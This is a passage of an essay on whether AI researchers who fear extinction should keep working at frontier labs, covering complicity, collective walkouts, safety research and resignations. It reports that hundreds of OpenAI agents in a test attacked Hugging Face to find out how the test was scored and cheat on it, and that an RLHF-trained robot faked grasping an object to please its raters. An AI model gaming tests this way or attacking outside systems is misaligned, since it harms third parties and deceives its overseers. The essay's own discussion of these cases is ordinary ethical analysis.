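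MacAskill doesn't defend working as a hit man or a concentration camp guard, partly because a decent person is unlikely to be able to do such work and partly because the moral objections are much stronger than those to working in oil or finance. He also treats some jobs differently because the person who takes them changes who suffers. Someone who speculates on wheat, for example, may hurt different poor people than another trader would have. He thinks this can still be justified if the harm is an unintended side effect and the trader either does less damage than a replacement would or does far more good with the money. He is comparing ways to do good, not arguing that anyone has a duty to choose one of them.

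His most striking example is Oskar Schindler, who ran factories for the Nazis and used the profits to buy the lives of 1,200 Jews. Schindler deliberately ran the factories less efficiently than another manager would have.

Dev is in almost the opposite position. Labs hire and promote capabilities researchers because they speed up the work, so if Dev is good at his job, he probably does more harm than his replacement would. To resemble Schindler, he would have to work badly on purpose. He could still give away his salary, as Sophie does. Charity evaluators estimate that the best global health programmes save a life for roughly $5,000, so saving 9,400 lives, to match Dev's expected toll, would cost about $47 million. A few researchers earn that much. But MacAskill accepts the common view that someone must save many more lives than one to justify causing one death, so even they might not be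 able to give enough.

MacAskill's argument is stronger for Dev's less talented colleagues. If one of them does slightly worse work than the next candidate would and gives away half their pay, his reasoning supports staying.

### Taking part without making a difference

It is wrong to shoot someone even if a hit man would have killed them a moment later anyway. 80,000 Hours uses this example to show why most moral theories that look beyond consequences reject premise 3.

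In *Complicity* (2000), Christopher Kutz argued that people are accountable for what a group does when they intentionally take part in it, whether or not their own part changes the result. In February 1945 more than a thousand Allied bombers attacked Dresden, and the raids and the fires they started killed about 25,000 people. The city would have burned just the same if any one crew had stayed on the ground, but on Kutz's account the crew members who took part are still accountable for the fire.

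Unlike the Allied crews, who set out to destroy a city, nobody in Dev's lab is trying to kill anyone, so Kutz's principle doesn't make Dev a participant in extinction. But he does take part in a joint project to build more capable AI, and he believes the project carries a 20% risk of killing everyone. If exposing people to that risk is wrong, which is a separate question, Dev shares responsibility for it even if the lab could replace him within a week.

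In *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin proposed a way to judge how blameworthy someone is for contributing to another person's wrong. Roughly, they multiply together how bad the wrong is, how responsible the contributor is for helping, and how much the help contributes, then add something for how far the contributor shares the wrongdoer's purpose. A small contribution to an enormous wrong can therefore still be serious. They also count help that could have been essential, even if somebody else stood ready to provide it.

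Dev does badly by these measures. He knows what he is contributing to and could find other work, the possible harm is about as great as any could be, and pretraining is close to the centre of the work that could cause it. A new recruit whose visa depends on the job and who has never heard the argument that AI could cause human extinction is much less to blame. An accountant at the lab may know everything Dev knows but contributes far less to making AI more capable.

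In a 1973 essay, Bernard Williams described George, an unemployed chemist with young children. An older colleague offers him a job in a laboratory that develops chemical and biological weapons. George strongly opposes such weapons, but if he refuses, the job will go to a man with no such scruples, who will develop them more enthusiastically. A utilitarian would tell George to take the job. Williams thought this advice ignored George's integrity, because it treated the commitments at the centre of his life as one more item to weigh against everybody else's preferences.

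MacAskill grants that George has a strong reason to refuse, but thinks people can be mistaken about what their commitments require. Friedrich Engels hated capitalism but worked for a capitalist firm to support Karl Marx's research. MacAskill sees this as a sign of integrity, because Engels did something he found repellent to serve what he most believed in.

A commenter on *Do you work at an AI lab?*, a plea for lab employees to resign, offered a version of George's dilemma. The commenter thought AI was more than 50% likely to kill everyone, but expected that anyone who resigned would be replaced by someone almost as good at capabilities research who cared far less about the danger. On this view, humanity would do better if worried researchers stayed until they could persuade their bosses to pause. The argument depends on whether these researchers have that much influence over their bosses,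 which also matters for people who stay to do safety work.

Without that influence, Dev's choice is easier than George's. George's refusal would protect his integrity but speed up work on the weapons. Dev's resignation would satisfy his conscience and also slow down the work he fears, if only slightly.

### Strikes and conditional promises

Whether a lab can replace its researchers depends on how many leave at once. Suppose that 50 good candidates are waiting for jobs at Dev's lab. If he leaves alone, the lab fills his post. If 300 of its 1,000 researchers leave on the same day, it can fill at most 50 of their posts. Each of the 300 can truthfully say that the lab could replace them, even though it couldn't replace the whole group.

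The walkout proposal tries to make use of this. Researchers would sign a pledge to stop capabilities work for a fixed number of months if a minimum number of employees at every frontier lab signed too. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* leaves both numbers open and suggests that a survey of lab staff could help set them. Signers could take unpaid leave, or come to work and do only safety research. A website would show how many had signed at each lab without naming the labs, so even if too few signed for the pledge to take effect, people could see how many researchers were willing to make sacrifices for a slowdown.

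Someone who signs gives up nothing unless enough others join, which removes the usual objection that one person's sacrifice is useless. But the organisers would have to check that signatories worked at the labs while keeping their identities from their employers. Participants could lose their jobs, and foreign staff on the common H-1B visa would then have 60 days to find a new sponsor. Researchers in China might face worse. Leaving out the Chinese labs would make the threshold easier to reach, but some American researchers might then refuse to sign. The proposal includes Meta and xAI because second-tier models aren't far behind the best.

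The Anthropic employee who favoured a worldwide moratorium has thought about leaving in these terms. They valued their capabilities work because it gave Anthropic more influence, but saw speeding up AI as a drawback. They wrote that they would probably quit "for decision theory reasons" if large fractions of staff at other labs felt the same way. They didn't expect to quit, because they saw no sign that meaningful groups elsewhere reasoned like this.

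The reasoning comes from the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. If two players think in exactly the same way, each can expect the other to reach the same decision, so it makes sense to cooperate. This reasoning fails against a player that betrays everyone automatically, which the employee called a "defect-bot". The employee thought other labs were too much like defect-bots for a unilateral resignation to be worthwhile.

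A conditional pledge suits someone with this view well, because it takes effect only if enough researchers sign, so they don't have to guess whether people at other labs think alike. To refuse it, the Anthropic employee would need another reason, such as believing that Anthropic should keep working even if its competitors' staff walked out. The employee was also writing before "Pacing the Frontier", whose signatures make it harder to assume that nobody at other labs shares the concern.

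A strike is a simpler form of joint refusal. *AI Company Employees Should Unionize* explains that American law protects workers who act together over their working conditions, even if there are only two of them and they have no official union. Many safety demands qualify, since AI that automates research also threatens researchers' jobs. Strikers whose demands have nothing to do with their working conditions lose that protection, but the essay argues that top researchers don't need it because firing dozens of them would do a lab too much damage.

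Unions at different labs could also make deals that their employers can't. For instance, OpenAI's researchers could refuse to build a model whose reasoning is harder to monitor, on condition that Anthropic's researchers refused too. Neither company would then have to worry that the other would build it first. The essay concedes that such a deal might be only borderline legal and wouldn't stop Meta or the Chinese company DeepSeek.

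So far, organised AI workers have mostly objected to military contracts. In 2018 Google employees campaigned against Project Maven, which used machine learning to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon. Andrias, in *The tech workers building AI are scared of it, too*, reports that the campaign led Google not to renew the contract. The employees had made themselves irreplaceable to Google, but the Pentagon turned to other companies, including Palantir, and Project Maven continued. In May 2026 Google DeepMind's British staff voted to unionise, which Lovely, in *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak*, called a first for a frontier AI company. Military work was again a main reason, and some staff had begun to consider "research strikes", according to *What if AI safety employees unionised*.

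After Coxon resigned, the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff set out to help employees hold companies to their safety commitments. Huamani reported that Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, asked people who stayed to think about "how to use your leverage in staying". That leverage may not last, because a strike works only while labs need people. One commenter on the walkout proposal warned that progress might already depend more on computing power and data than on researchers. If so, a walkout would slow the industry less than you would expect from the number of people who walked out. Researchers who expect AI to take over their work within a year or two also can't put off organising until the danger is clearer.

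### Whether to blame those who stay

Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, argued in an online discussion in 2025 that critics should stigmatise people who work in the AGI industry, which tries to build AI that matches or exceeds human ability. He wanted critics to call these workers evil and shun them, and he included safety researchers whose work he regarded as public relations. In his view, workers could redeem themselves by exposing what they had seen and joining the campaign against superintelligence. Miller thought ordinary people judge a threat by how its opponents behave, so parents who say someone is endangering their children don't seem serious if they stay friends with that person.

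He also argued that gentler methods had failed. AI companies and their critics had talked politely for a decade, while the companies moved faster and salaries grew large enough to ease people's consciences. He compared AI, which could kill eight billion people, with tobacco, which kills about eight million a year and whose makers society already condemns.

Several people in the discussion accepted that the work was terribly wrong but not that everyone who did it was evil. One argued that calling the work evil, rather than the person, makes it easier for that person to change their mind gradually. Others brought up Adolf Eichmann, who organised the deportation of Jews to Nazi death camps. An alignment researcher at OpenAI, most of whose extended family had died in the Holocaust, found the comparison abhorrent. The researcher doubted that stigma would deter anyone and said they had become less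 willing to talk to the people who used it.

Stigma would also affect how replaceable researchers are. MacAskill notes that morally controversial jobs often pay more because fewer people want them. If enough skilled candidates stayed away from AI labs out of shame, researchers who left would be harder to replace. But stigma works best on people who care what others think of them. If it drove out only the most scrupulous researchers, the labs would replace them with people who worried less about the danger.

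The capabilities researcher who saw a 25% chance of a horrible mistake defended most lab staff as acting in good faith. The researcher said their colleagues ranged from unremarkable people who tell themselves a vague story about doing good to deeply principled people trying their best. They thought working at an AI lab showed less of a moral failing than working for a tobacco company, even though its effects could be far worse, because most AI researchers don't believe they are doing harm. They accepted that some staff were negligent or wilfully ignorant, but thought most people would fail in the same way.

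Others replied that good intentions don't remove responsibility. For example, someone who works hard for a company that turns out to be a fraud should help to repay the victims, even if they suspected nothing. They added that most people never fail in this way because they never take a job with so much power over everyone else.

Good faith makes people less blameworthy, though their work is just as dangerous. It is a strong defence for an optimist who has looked into the risk of extinction and honestly puts it at 0.1%. Dev can't use it, because he puts the risk at 20%. He can only say he honestly believes his work makes no difference. That is a poor excuse if he has never asked what his lab would do without him or whether his colleagues would leave with him.

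## Safety research and influence from inside a lab

Unlike Dev, many worried employees think their work makes a difference, and that it makes everyone safer. Smartmania reports that Neel Nanda told Palisade Research he would leave Google DeepMind if he didn't believe his work directly reduced the risk. If he is right about his work, the duty to desist doesn't apply to it. But having a safety job doesn't prove that the work reduces the risk, because a method invented to make AI safer can also make it more capable or easier to sell.

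### Which work the duty to desist covers

The duty covers work that shortens timelines or raises the probability of extinction. Common kinds of work at a lab differ on both counts:

| Work | Likely effect on timelines | Likely effect on the risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Shortens them directly | Raises it, unless putting this lab ahead makes everyone safer |
| Product work | Shortens them by bringing in money | Probably raises it a little |
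| Training from human feedback | Shortens them by making models more useful | Disputed |
| Interpretability | Usually small | Probably lowers it |
| Evaluations | Usually small | Lowers it if the lab acts on the results |

Product work can accelerate the risk even when it doesn't make the underlying model more capable. If an engineer builds a spreadsheet tool on top of Claude, for example, customers' payments for the tool help fund the training of the next model.

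Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model when it produces an answer, might one day reveal that a system is planning to deceive people. It can also give other researchers ideas for new models. In 2022 a team at Anthropic described induction heads, parts of a language model that detect a repeated sequence and continue it. Later that year a group based mainly at Stanford used simple tests inspired by that finding to design H3, a new type of language model meant to handle long texts with less computation.

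*Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* treats such effects as a reason not to do safety research at these companies at all. Tools for inspecting and aligning models help engineers turn those models into products, and findings about dangerous abilities can inspire others to build models that have them. The essay also argues that safety researchers can't catch up, because their colleagues keep making the models more complex and connecting them to more of the outside world. These are real drawbacks, but the essay doesn't show how large they are compared with the benefits.

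Evaluations, which test what a model can do and how it behaves, can be dangerous if a lab runs them carelessly. The July break-in at Hugging Face began in a cybersecurity test. Frenkel, Volz and Freedman (2026) reported in *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security* that two employees had warned executives by email months earlier that OpenAI wasn't monitoring its newest models properly during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as fast as possible so the models could come out on time. According to the employees, the executives added no further protections.

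Safety research can be justified even if it slightly speeds up AI. Suppose a new safety method brings dangerous AI forward by ten days. On the earlier assumption that a year's acceleration adds one percentage point to the risk, ten days add about 0.027 points, or 2.2 million expected deaths. That is a terrible harm, but if the method also lowered the risk by 0.1 points, it would prevent more than three times as many deaths. If it only made today's chatbots more polite and failed on superintelligence, it would add those expected deaths without preventing any.

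### The dispute over human feedback

The best-known method with both effects is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Christiano, Leike, Amodei and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published an influential version of it in 2017. People compare two answers from a model and choose the one they prefer. A second model learns to predict their choices by giving every answer a score. If two answers score *a* and *b*, it predicts that people will prefer the first with probability

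1 / (1 + e^(−(*a* − *b*)))

so an answer that leads by two points should win about 88% of the time. The engineers adjust the scoring model until its predictions fit the choices people actually made. Then they train the main model to produce answers that score highly, usually with a penalty for straying too far from how it wrote before.

In the 2017 experiments, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 human comparisons, without anyone writing down a definition of a backflip. Another robot was supposed to grasp an object, but because people rewarded what they saw, it learned to put its hand between the object and the camera so that it only appeared to be grasping it. A superintelligence trained this way might likewise learn to produce plans that look good to people who can't check them.

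The commercial value of RLHF became clear in 2022. OpenAI applied it to a model with 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and found that people preferred this model's answers to those of the ordinary GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. ChatGPT, which also used RLHF, came out that November.

In a 2023 essay, Christiano defended his work on RLHF from 2017 to 2020. He thought researchers had to get the simplest approach to alignment working before they could study how it fails and build something better, such as a system in which AI helps people judge AI. He also thought the work's effect on AI timelines was modest, because the idea was fairly obvious and others would have developed it before long.

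His critics included Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, a forum where much of this argument takes place. Habryka thought that RLHF had helped make ChatGPT a success, and that ChatGPT had drawn money into AI and pushed Google into the race. Others complained that RLHF hides a model's faults from the people who most need to see them, because a model trained to sound helpful and modest looks safer than it is.

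Somebody would probably have invented RLHF anyway, but getting it a year or two earlier matters when a successful product attracts billions of dollars. The benefit to safety is harder to judge. RLHF taught models to follow instructions and refuse some dangerous requests, yet nine years after the 2017 paper Marks still describes the available methods as able only to nudge behaviour. Someone who refines RLHF today needs a reason to think it will still work on systems more capable than the people who judge them, and can't assume the work counts as safety research just because its inventors were worried about safety.

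### Safety scores that rise with ability

A lab might try to settle such questions by measuring whether its models are getting safer. In 2024 Richard Ren and colleagues, many of them at the Center for AI Safety, showed why this is difficult. They gave dozens of models standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, and combined the results into one score for general ability. Then they checked how closely that score tracked the models' results on tests used to measure safety.

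Scores on safety tests often rose with general ability. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, the correlation with general ability was about 0.8, where 1 would mean that the two rankings were identical. A company could therefore train a larger model, see its score on such a test improve and announce progress on safety. Ren and colleagues called this "safetywashing". On some other tests, more able models scored worse because they knew more that could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon.

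Scores on these safety tests correlate with models' general ability, so a researcher can use a better score as evidence that their work reduced the danger only if they compare models of similar ability. The correlation doesn't prove that a particular research project makes AI more capable. Taller children read better than shorter ones because they are usually older, but teaching a child to read doesn't make them grow.

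The models in that study are now old, and the July break-in suggests that newer models can be more capable without behaving better. Smartmania reports that METR and Redwood Research found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 700 joined the attack, mainly to find out how the test was scored and to cheat on it. Less capable agents could not have carried out such an attack.

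### Whether slowing down stores up a jump

In his 2023 essay, Christiano also argued more generally against holding research back. If nobody had developed RLHF, he argued, language models would still have had most of the same underlying abilities, but people would have kept underestimating them. Progress would then have been sudden once somebody found out how to use those abilities. AI researchers call this stored-up progress an overhang. An overhang of computing power can also build up if chips keep improving while labs stop training larger models.

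Suppose that with steady progress, AI good enough to reveal the main safety problems arrives in five years, and dangerous AI arrives in ten. Researchers then have five years to study systems that resemble the dangerous ones. Suppose instead that holding back delays the systems useful for research to year seven, but the dangerous ones only to year eleven. Everyone gets an extra year before dangerous AI arrives, but researchers have only four years with the systems they most need to study.

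| | Years before useful systems exist | Years between useful and dangerous systems |
|---|---|---|
| Steady progress | 5 | 5 |
| Holding back | 7 | 4 |

Holding back gains two early years and loses one late year, so it helps safety research unless a late year is worth more than two early ones, which it might be. Bostrom also expects safety research to go fastest when researchers can examine the real system.

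But the jump is smaller if slower progress also discourages investors from paying for chips, because less computing power builds up in the meantime. Governments could also limit the jump by controlling how quickly companies resume after a pause. And the argument assumes that people will use the late years for safety. If they spend those years racing, they gain little from the gradual warning.

The overhang argument has also become less useful to capabilities researchers. It was strongest when labs were spending little and models had abilities that hardly anyone had noticed. Someone who now invents a faster way to pretrain models adds new abilities as well as bringing out existing ones. To justify that by pointing to an overhang, they have to show that somebody would otherwise have found the method later and all at once.

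### The case for staying

Much safety research needs access to the most capable models. An article in Down To Earth, published the week after Coxon resigned, compares this to spaceflight, where engineers can study a spacecraft's safety on the ground but can't fully test it without going to space. Academics can study released models, but if dangerous behaviour first appears in an unreleased one, the lab's own staff may be the only people able to study it.

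Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, joined Anthropic in 2025 partly because he saw so much useful work that nobody was doing. He argued for joining a company like Anthropic in a July 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*. The projects he had noticed included building deceptive models to learn how to detect deception, and preventing anyone from planting secret loyalties in a model during training.

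He also told the interviewer, Wiblin, that Anthropic's rivals would be delighted if it slowed down, because they would have a better chance of winning and could hire people who wanted to work at the frontier. But according to Smartmania, Geoffrey Irving told Reuters that companies exaggerate the extent to which the race is purely a coordination problem, and that they could stop on their own. Both may be partly right, since a lab that stopped would give up some influence over the race and remove one of the reasons its rivals give for continuing.

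Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who had worked at Open Philanthropy since 2019, joined Anthropic in November 2025 to help write Claude's constitution, the document that sets out how the company wants Claude to behave. Shortly before he started, he published an essay in which he put the chance that AI will destroy humanity's entire future at 10 percent or more. He wrote that Anthropic itself could play an important part in the catastrophe, and that everyone who works there should "face this fact directly".

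Carlsmith didn't think the medical and economic benefits of superintelligence could justify the current danger. He thought the only workable defence of trying to build it was that somebody else would do so anyway, and he supported a global effort to stop anyone from building it until people understood the technology much better. He joined Anthropic because he thought a careful frontier company could do things outsiders couldn't, such as testing safety methods on the newest models, setting an example for other companies and giving governments credible evidence of danger. A world without Anthropic seemed worse to him than the present one.

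He saw a problem with that comparison, because without Anthropic, some of its staff might be making other companies safer or working for governments. He also worried that the company was attracting too much of the world's safety talent, which makes it harder for the field to notice a mistake that everyone there shares.

Carlsmith didn't think his decision to work at Anthropic depended on whether the company does more good than harm. He accepted that an employee usually adds to whatever an organisation is doing, so a job at a harmful company is likely to be harmful. But some jobs reduce the harm. A safety inspector at a dangerous chemical plant may be doing good even if the plant should close. This is a reasonable defence of safety staff, though it doesn't cover colleagues who work on pretraining.

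The hope that a careful company will stay in front depends on that company remaining careful when it is expensive to do so. Anthropic's record in 2026 is mixed. In February, according to The Next Web, it dropped a unilateral commitment from its safety policy. The same month, it refused to let the Pentagon use Claude without limits on autonomous weapons and surveillance, even though officials threatened to cut the company off from military contractors.

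People at nearly every lab can also argue that theirs is the most careful. OpenAI's founders wanted a counterweight to Google, and several of OpenAI's senior staff left to start Anthropic because they thought they could be more careful. If employees at four labs each believe that theirs is the most careful, at least three groups are wrong. An employee who relies on this belief should ask what evidence for it would convince a sceptical friend at a rival company.

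### Why some people left

News reports often list resignations from AI labs as though they were all protests against extinction. The reasons that people gave were more varied.

Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly when human-level AI arrived. He was very worried about catastrophe, so his reason was close to Coxon's. He told Fortune that about 30 people there had worked on the safety of human-level AI, and that about 16 remained by August. Nobody had organised the departures, and he thought people were "individually giving up".

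Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's team for controlling superintelligence, resigned the following month. He wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get enough computing power. He soon joined Anthropic. So he had concluded that OpenAI was a bad place to do safety research, but he was still willing to do it at another frontier lab.

Mrinank Sharma, who led a safety team at Anthropic, left in February 2026 with a letter that described the world as "in peril" from AI and other crises. Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) notes that he gave no specific reason for leaving, though he wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions. His letter is poor evidence either way on whether Anthropic was increasing the risk of extinction.

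Alex Turner left Google DeepMind over a military contract, not because he puts the chance of AI doom at 25%. Shapira reports both the dispute and the estimate in *Google DeepMind AI Safety Researcher Who Just RESIGNED Says P(Doom) is 25%*. But Turner also thinks that alignment research is going better than expected, and in *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026) he wrote that he would probably have stayed a few more months if Google hadn't signed. He did connect the contract to the risk of doom, because Google's AI would run in secure military data centres, where by default nobody with the right training would read its reasoning for signs of deception.

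On 4 December 2026 Vie McCoy announced their resignation from OpenAI. *OpenAI Researcher Resigns, Warns Humanity Could Be Ruled by Machines* (The Intellectualist, 2026) reproduces part of the statement. McCoy suspected that people were on course to lose control of their future permanently, and had begun to feel that the work was "no longer helping". McCoy called this fear "p(zoo) rather than p(doom)", meaning a future in which people survive and are looked after by machines but no longer govern themselves.

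Two others left because they thought they could be more useful elsewhere. Joshua Achiam, who had led work on OpenAI's mission and safety, left in July 2026 after nearly nine years. Expansión's *La directora de ética de OpenAI se va en plena fuga* (2026) reports that he thought he could pursue AI safety from outside a frontier lab. Jeffrey Ladish, formerly of Anthropic, told Palisade Research that he had left because AI development needs real government oversight.

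So Coxon and Kokotajlo are the clearest examples of people who left because they thought their company was taking an unacceptable risk of catastrophe. The rest had lost faith in their employer or their own usefulness, or objected to something else. Their reasons are still relevant to someone who stays for the sake of safety, because the case for staying depends on the work being useful and the employer listening.

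Resignation letters are a biased sample, though. A researcher who persuades a manager to delay a dangerous test has no reason to write one, and may be unable to tell anyone what happened.

### What a seat at the table achieves

Turner's essay describes in unusual detail what he tried to change as a Google employee. In early 2026 he tried to stop Google from supplying AI to immigration enforcement, and then from signing a Pentagon contract without firm limits. He judged that Google wouldn't mind losing 100 ordinary engineers but might listen if about ten irreplaceable ones were ready to leave. He wrote to three chief executives within the company, but none replied. He later got a meeting with Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist.

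Turner then wrote a 25-page proposal with contract terms and an oversight system. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, passed it to senior policy staff, who did nothing with it that Turner could see. NDTV reports that more than 250 employees backed a petition. In late April news came out that Google had signed a contract stating that the military "should not" use the AI for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but Turner points out that those words aren't binding.

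Hassabis had defended working within Google by saying that "when a safety issue comes up, you can help to decide it". Turner asks what that influence is worth if it couldn't secure one binding term on the clearest question of principle DeepMind had faced. The challenge is fair, but it rests on one decision, made when the government was threatening companies that refused. Turner also reports that Google had dropped out of a $100 million contest to develop drone swarms after an internal ethics review. Staff may have much more say over how a lab tests a model than over whether it does business with the Pentagon.

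The evidence from OpenAI is more directly about safety. It includes the two ignored warnings about testing and the testimony of David Robinson, who had led a safety team there. Infobae's *OpenAI seguía entrenando modelos de IA peligrosos pese a sus propias advertencias* (2026) reports that he said the company kept training and releasing the same dangerous models it was warning people about. Responding to an earlier essay by Robinson, an OpenAI spokesman had said that the company pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down.

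Wiblin is more hopeful in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*. He thinks objections from staff, journalists and campaigners have changed companies' behaviour remarkably often for the effort involved. Many people in the companies want to do the right thing, and managers fear that if people lose respect for the company, staff will leave or recruiting will become harder.

That second reason fits a theory from the economist Albert Hirschman. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), he argued that members of a failing organisation can leave or complain, and that complaints carry more weight when the people who make them could leave. But if the most concerned members leave too quickly, nobody remains to complain. A safety researcher therefore gives up influence by resigning at the first disappointment, but also has less influence if they would never resign.

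Brookings, a US research institute, published an essay noting that perhaps no employee could stop the release of a risky model alone, since executives control the enormous budgets. It is unreasonable to expect each safety researcher to prevent a launch, but they can reasonably ask themselves whether they have ever got a test extended, a safeguard added or a warning published.

### Pay, habit and borrowed respectability

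Someone who believes that the most useful work they can do is also very well paid has reason to recheck their reasoning. When Palisade asked Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind about the suspicion that warnings are marketing, she encouraged people to be suspicious, because a lab pays her.

Shares create a sharper conflict of interest than salaries. Suppose a safety researcher holds $5 million in their company's shares and thinks dropping out of the race would cut the share price by 80%. If the company followed their advice to drop out, they would expect to lose $4 million. One reader of Carlsmith's essay argued that people who judge whether a company's models are safe shouldn't hold its shares at all. An Anthropic employee replied that they hardly ever thought about the value of their shares when arguing for commercially costly decisions, and that friendships and a secure, prestigious job probably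 biased them more. Another reader answered that people don't notice everything that influences them, and the employee agreed that this was a risk.

The employee had made a binding pledge to give half of their shares to charity. That makes greed a less likely motive, but it doesn't remove the conflict of interest. According to the same employee, Anthropic gives three dollars for every dollar that early staff donate, on up to half of their shares. If someone with $5 million in shares gives away half and the company matches it in shares, charities receive $10 million. If the shares fell 80%, the charities would lose $8 million and the donor $2 million. A generous person might find that harder to accept than a loss that was only their own.

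Karnofsky has a more extreme conflict of interest, since his wife is a co-founder and the president of Anthropic. He acknowledges that nobody could regard him as independent. His arguments may still be good, but people who rely on his judgement about whether Anthropic should stop would do well to seek a second opinion.

Habit matters too, since small compromises can add up, as Bagiński and Buteau described. In an online discussion about this danger, one person suggested that researchers live on much less than a lab salary, keep close friends outside the industry, and announce in advance which events would make them seriously consider leaving, all of which make it easier to leave later.

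Safety staff can also give a lab a better reputation than it deserves. Carlsmith recognised that his move might suggest more approval than he felt, and said this was partly why he published his reservations. Turner makes a related point about promises. Hassabis and other senior Google staff had pledged never to support autonomous weapons. If people who signed such a pledge stay on and say nothing when their company sells AI to a military that wants those weapons, outsiders will take their next pledge less seriously.

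A researcher can reduce the false reassurance by speaking as frankly as Hubinger did. But a company benefits from its safety team even when nobody speaks for it, and most of the people the team reassures will never read a researcher's post on X.

Some critics conclude that safety jobs at large companies are mainly ceremonial, but even a ceremonial job might have some value. People who know what goes on inside a lab can use that knowledge later in government or research, and capabilities researchers may take the danger more seriously if they eat lunch with a worried colleague. These benefits could justify a job that barely accelerates AI development, but they are too small to justify much acceleration.

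### Conditions for staying

A researcher who fears extinction and works at a frontier lab can make their decision easier to defend by meeting four conditions that somebody else could check:

1. They have written down why they expect their own work to reduce the risk by more than it accelerates it.
2. They have told someone outside the lab which events would make them leave, and when they will next review the decision.
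3. They are free to tell the public how dangerous they think AI is, and they have used that freedom.
4. They can point to something the lab did differently because of them or their team.

Exit criteria are easy to make too vague. In a 2025 interview, Karnofsky, speaking only for himself, said he would want no part in building an AI that could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to. He said he wouldn't use a particular level of ability as a reason to stop. If the signs were unclear, he would ask what a pause would achieve, which he thought was a difficult political judgement.

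This describes the problem sensibly but leaves most realistic cases open. When hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face to cheat in a test, people could reasonably disagree about whether that showed bad intentions or bad training. A criterion is more useful if it is an event that a friend could recognise, such as "the lab trains its next model after its own safety team has said in writing that it can't monitor it". Turner gives people who signed the weapons pledge three honest options: explain publicly how staying is consistent with it, admit that they no longer hold to it, or quit. The same options apply equally well to a researcher whose own criterion for leaving has been met.

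Researchers may have less freedom to speak in practice than on paper. The three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October had thought they were allowed to work with outside groups. By contrast, the *Wall Street Journal* investigation carried by Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic told its employees to share information with visiting METR staff, except for categories such as model design. Researchers should find out what these limits are before an emergency.

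A new employee can't meet the fourth condition on their first day, so they need a deadline for meeting it. Someone who has had no effect after two years should stop citing influence as their reason to stay. They may still have another reason if their research is useful whether or not managers listen to them.

Carlsmith is a good test case for these conditions because he published his reasoning before he began. According to Forethought's profile page *Joe Carlsmith*, he still works on the constitution. This work doesn't speed up pretraining, although a better-behaved Claude may attract more customers. He raised the main objection himself, that an AI that wipes out humanity will probably be disobeying its instructions, so better instructions may not help. He thought the work was worth trying anyway. He therefore meets the first condition, though the expected benefits are modest.

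He easily meets the third. Before he joined, Anthropic agreed that he could write freely about AI if he made clear that he spoke only for himself, and that he would need approval only to write about his work there. He said he would regard unexpected restrictions as a strong reason to leave.

His exit criteria are weaker. He wrote that he would leave if he came to think the job was a mistake, and that Anthropic might one day have to drop out of the race on its own. But his essay doesn't name an event that would show it was time, and a reader asked him what conditions he had in mind. He also accepted company shares that would vest only if he stayed long enough, while planning to keep his finances secure enough that he could afford to leave or see the shares lose value.

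Outsiders can't easily tell whether Carlsmith has had any influence, since they can read Claude's constitution but can't see which parts would be different without him. Anthropic's lobbying is a clearer test of whether the company listens to people who share his views. He supports efforts to ensure that no private company can put everyone's life at risk. Yet Wiblin reported in December 2026 that Anthropic had been quietly circulating a draft federal law under which the government could halt the training of a model only by proving to a single court in Washington that there was an imminent danger. Each order would expire after 45 days, and it was unclear whether a credible 10% chance of human extinction in the following year would be enough to obtain one.

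Carlsmith doesn't run Anthropic's policy team, and he said when he joined that he might want stricter regulation than the company did. The draft doesn't prove that he should resign, but he and his colleagues can ask who wrote that clause, object to it and see whether the company changes it.

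## Helpful work: required or beyond duty

If Carlsmith stopped working on Claude's constitution to write about something else, few people would think he had wronged them. A pretraining researcher who left a lab to teach mathematics might hope for the same tolerance, since teaching endangers nobody. But the researcher would be leaving behind a danger they helped create and that few others understand as well as they do.

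### Where duty stops

In "Saints and Heroes" (1958), the philosopher J. O. Urmson argued that moral theories sorted acts into duties, wrongs and acts that don't matter morally, which left out good acts that aren't duties. He described a soldier who throws himself on a live grenade to save his comrades. The act clearly matters morally, but it wasn't the soldier's duty, because nobody could have blamed him for taking cover. Urmson thought the same of a doctor who volunteers to work in a city with the plague. The doctor is the better comparison for an AI researcher, who would have to give up years of a comfortable life rather than make one split-second decision.

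Both acts are supererogatory, or beyond duty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supererogation* (2002) traces the idea to Roman Catholic teaching, which distinguished commandments for everyone from advice for people who wanted to be perfect. Not everyone accepts the category. Chopra replied in *Professor Urmson on 'saints and Heroes'* that the older three-part scheme was defensible, and some philosophers still hold that the best available act is always a duty.

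Many of those who accept that some good acts go beyond duty say these acts are optional because they demand too much of the person. John Rawls held that such acts would normally be duties if they didn't involve so much loss or risk for the person who does them. If he was right, helping is optional only when it involves that much loss or risk. A researcher who could move to a safety team on the same pay, and would enjoy the work as much, would lose little by moving and so couldn't call the move optional for this reason.

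Thirty years after his essay, Urmson regretted bringing the word "supererogation" into moral philosophy, because it lumped heroism together with ordinary considerateness. Helpful work on AI varies just as much, from twenty years of badly paid alignment research to an afternoon spent answering a civil servant's questions.

### Adding to the danger and failing to reduce it

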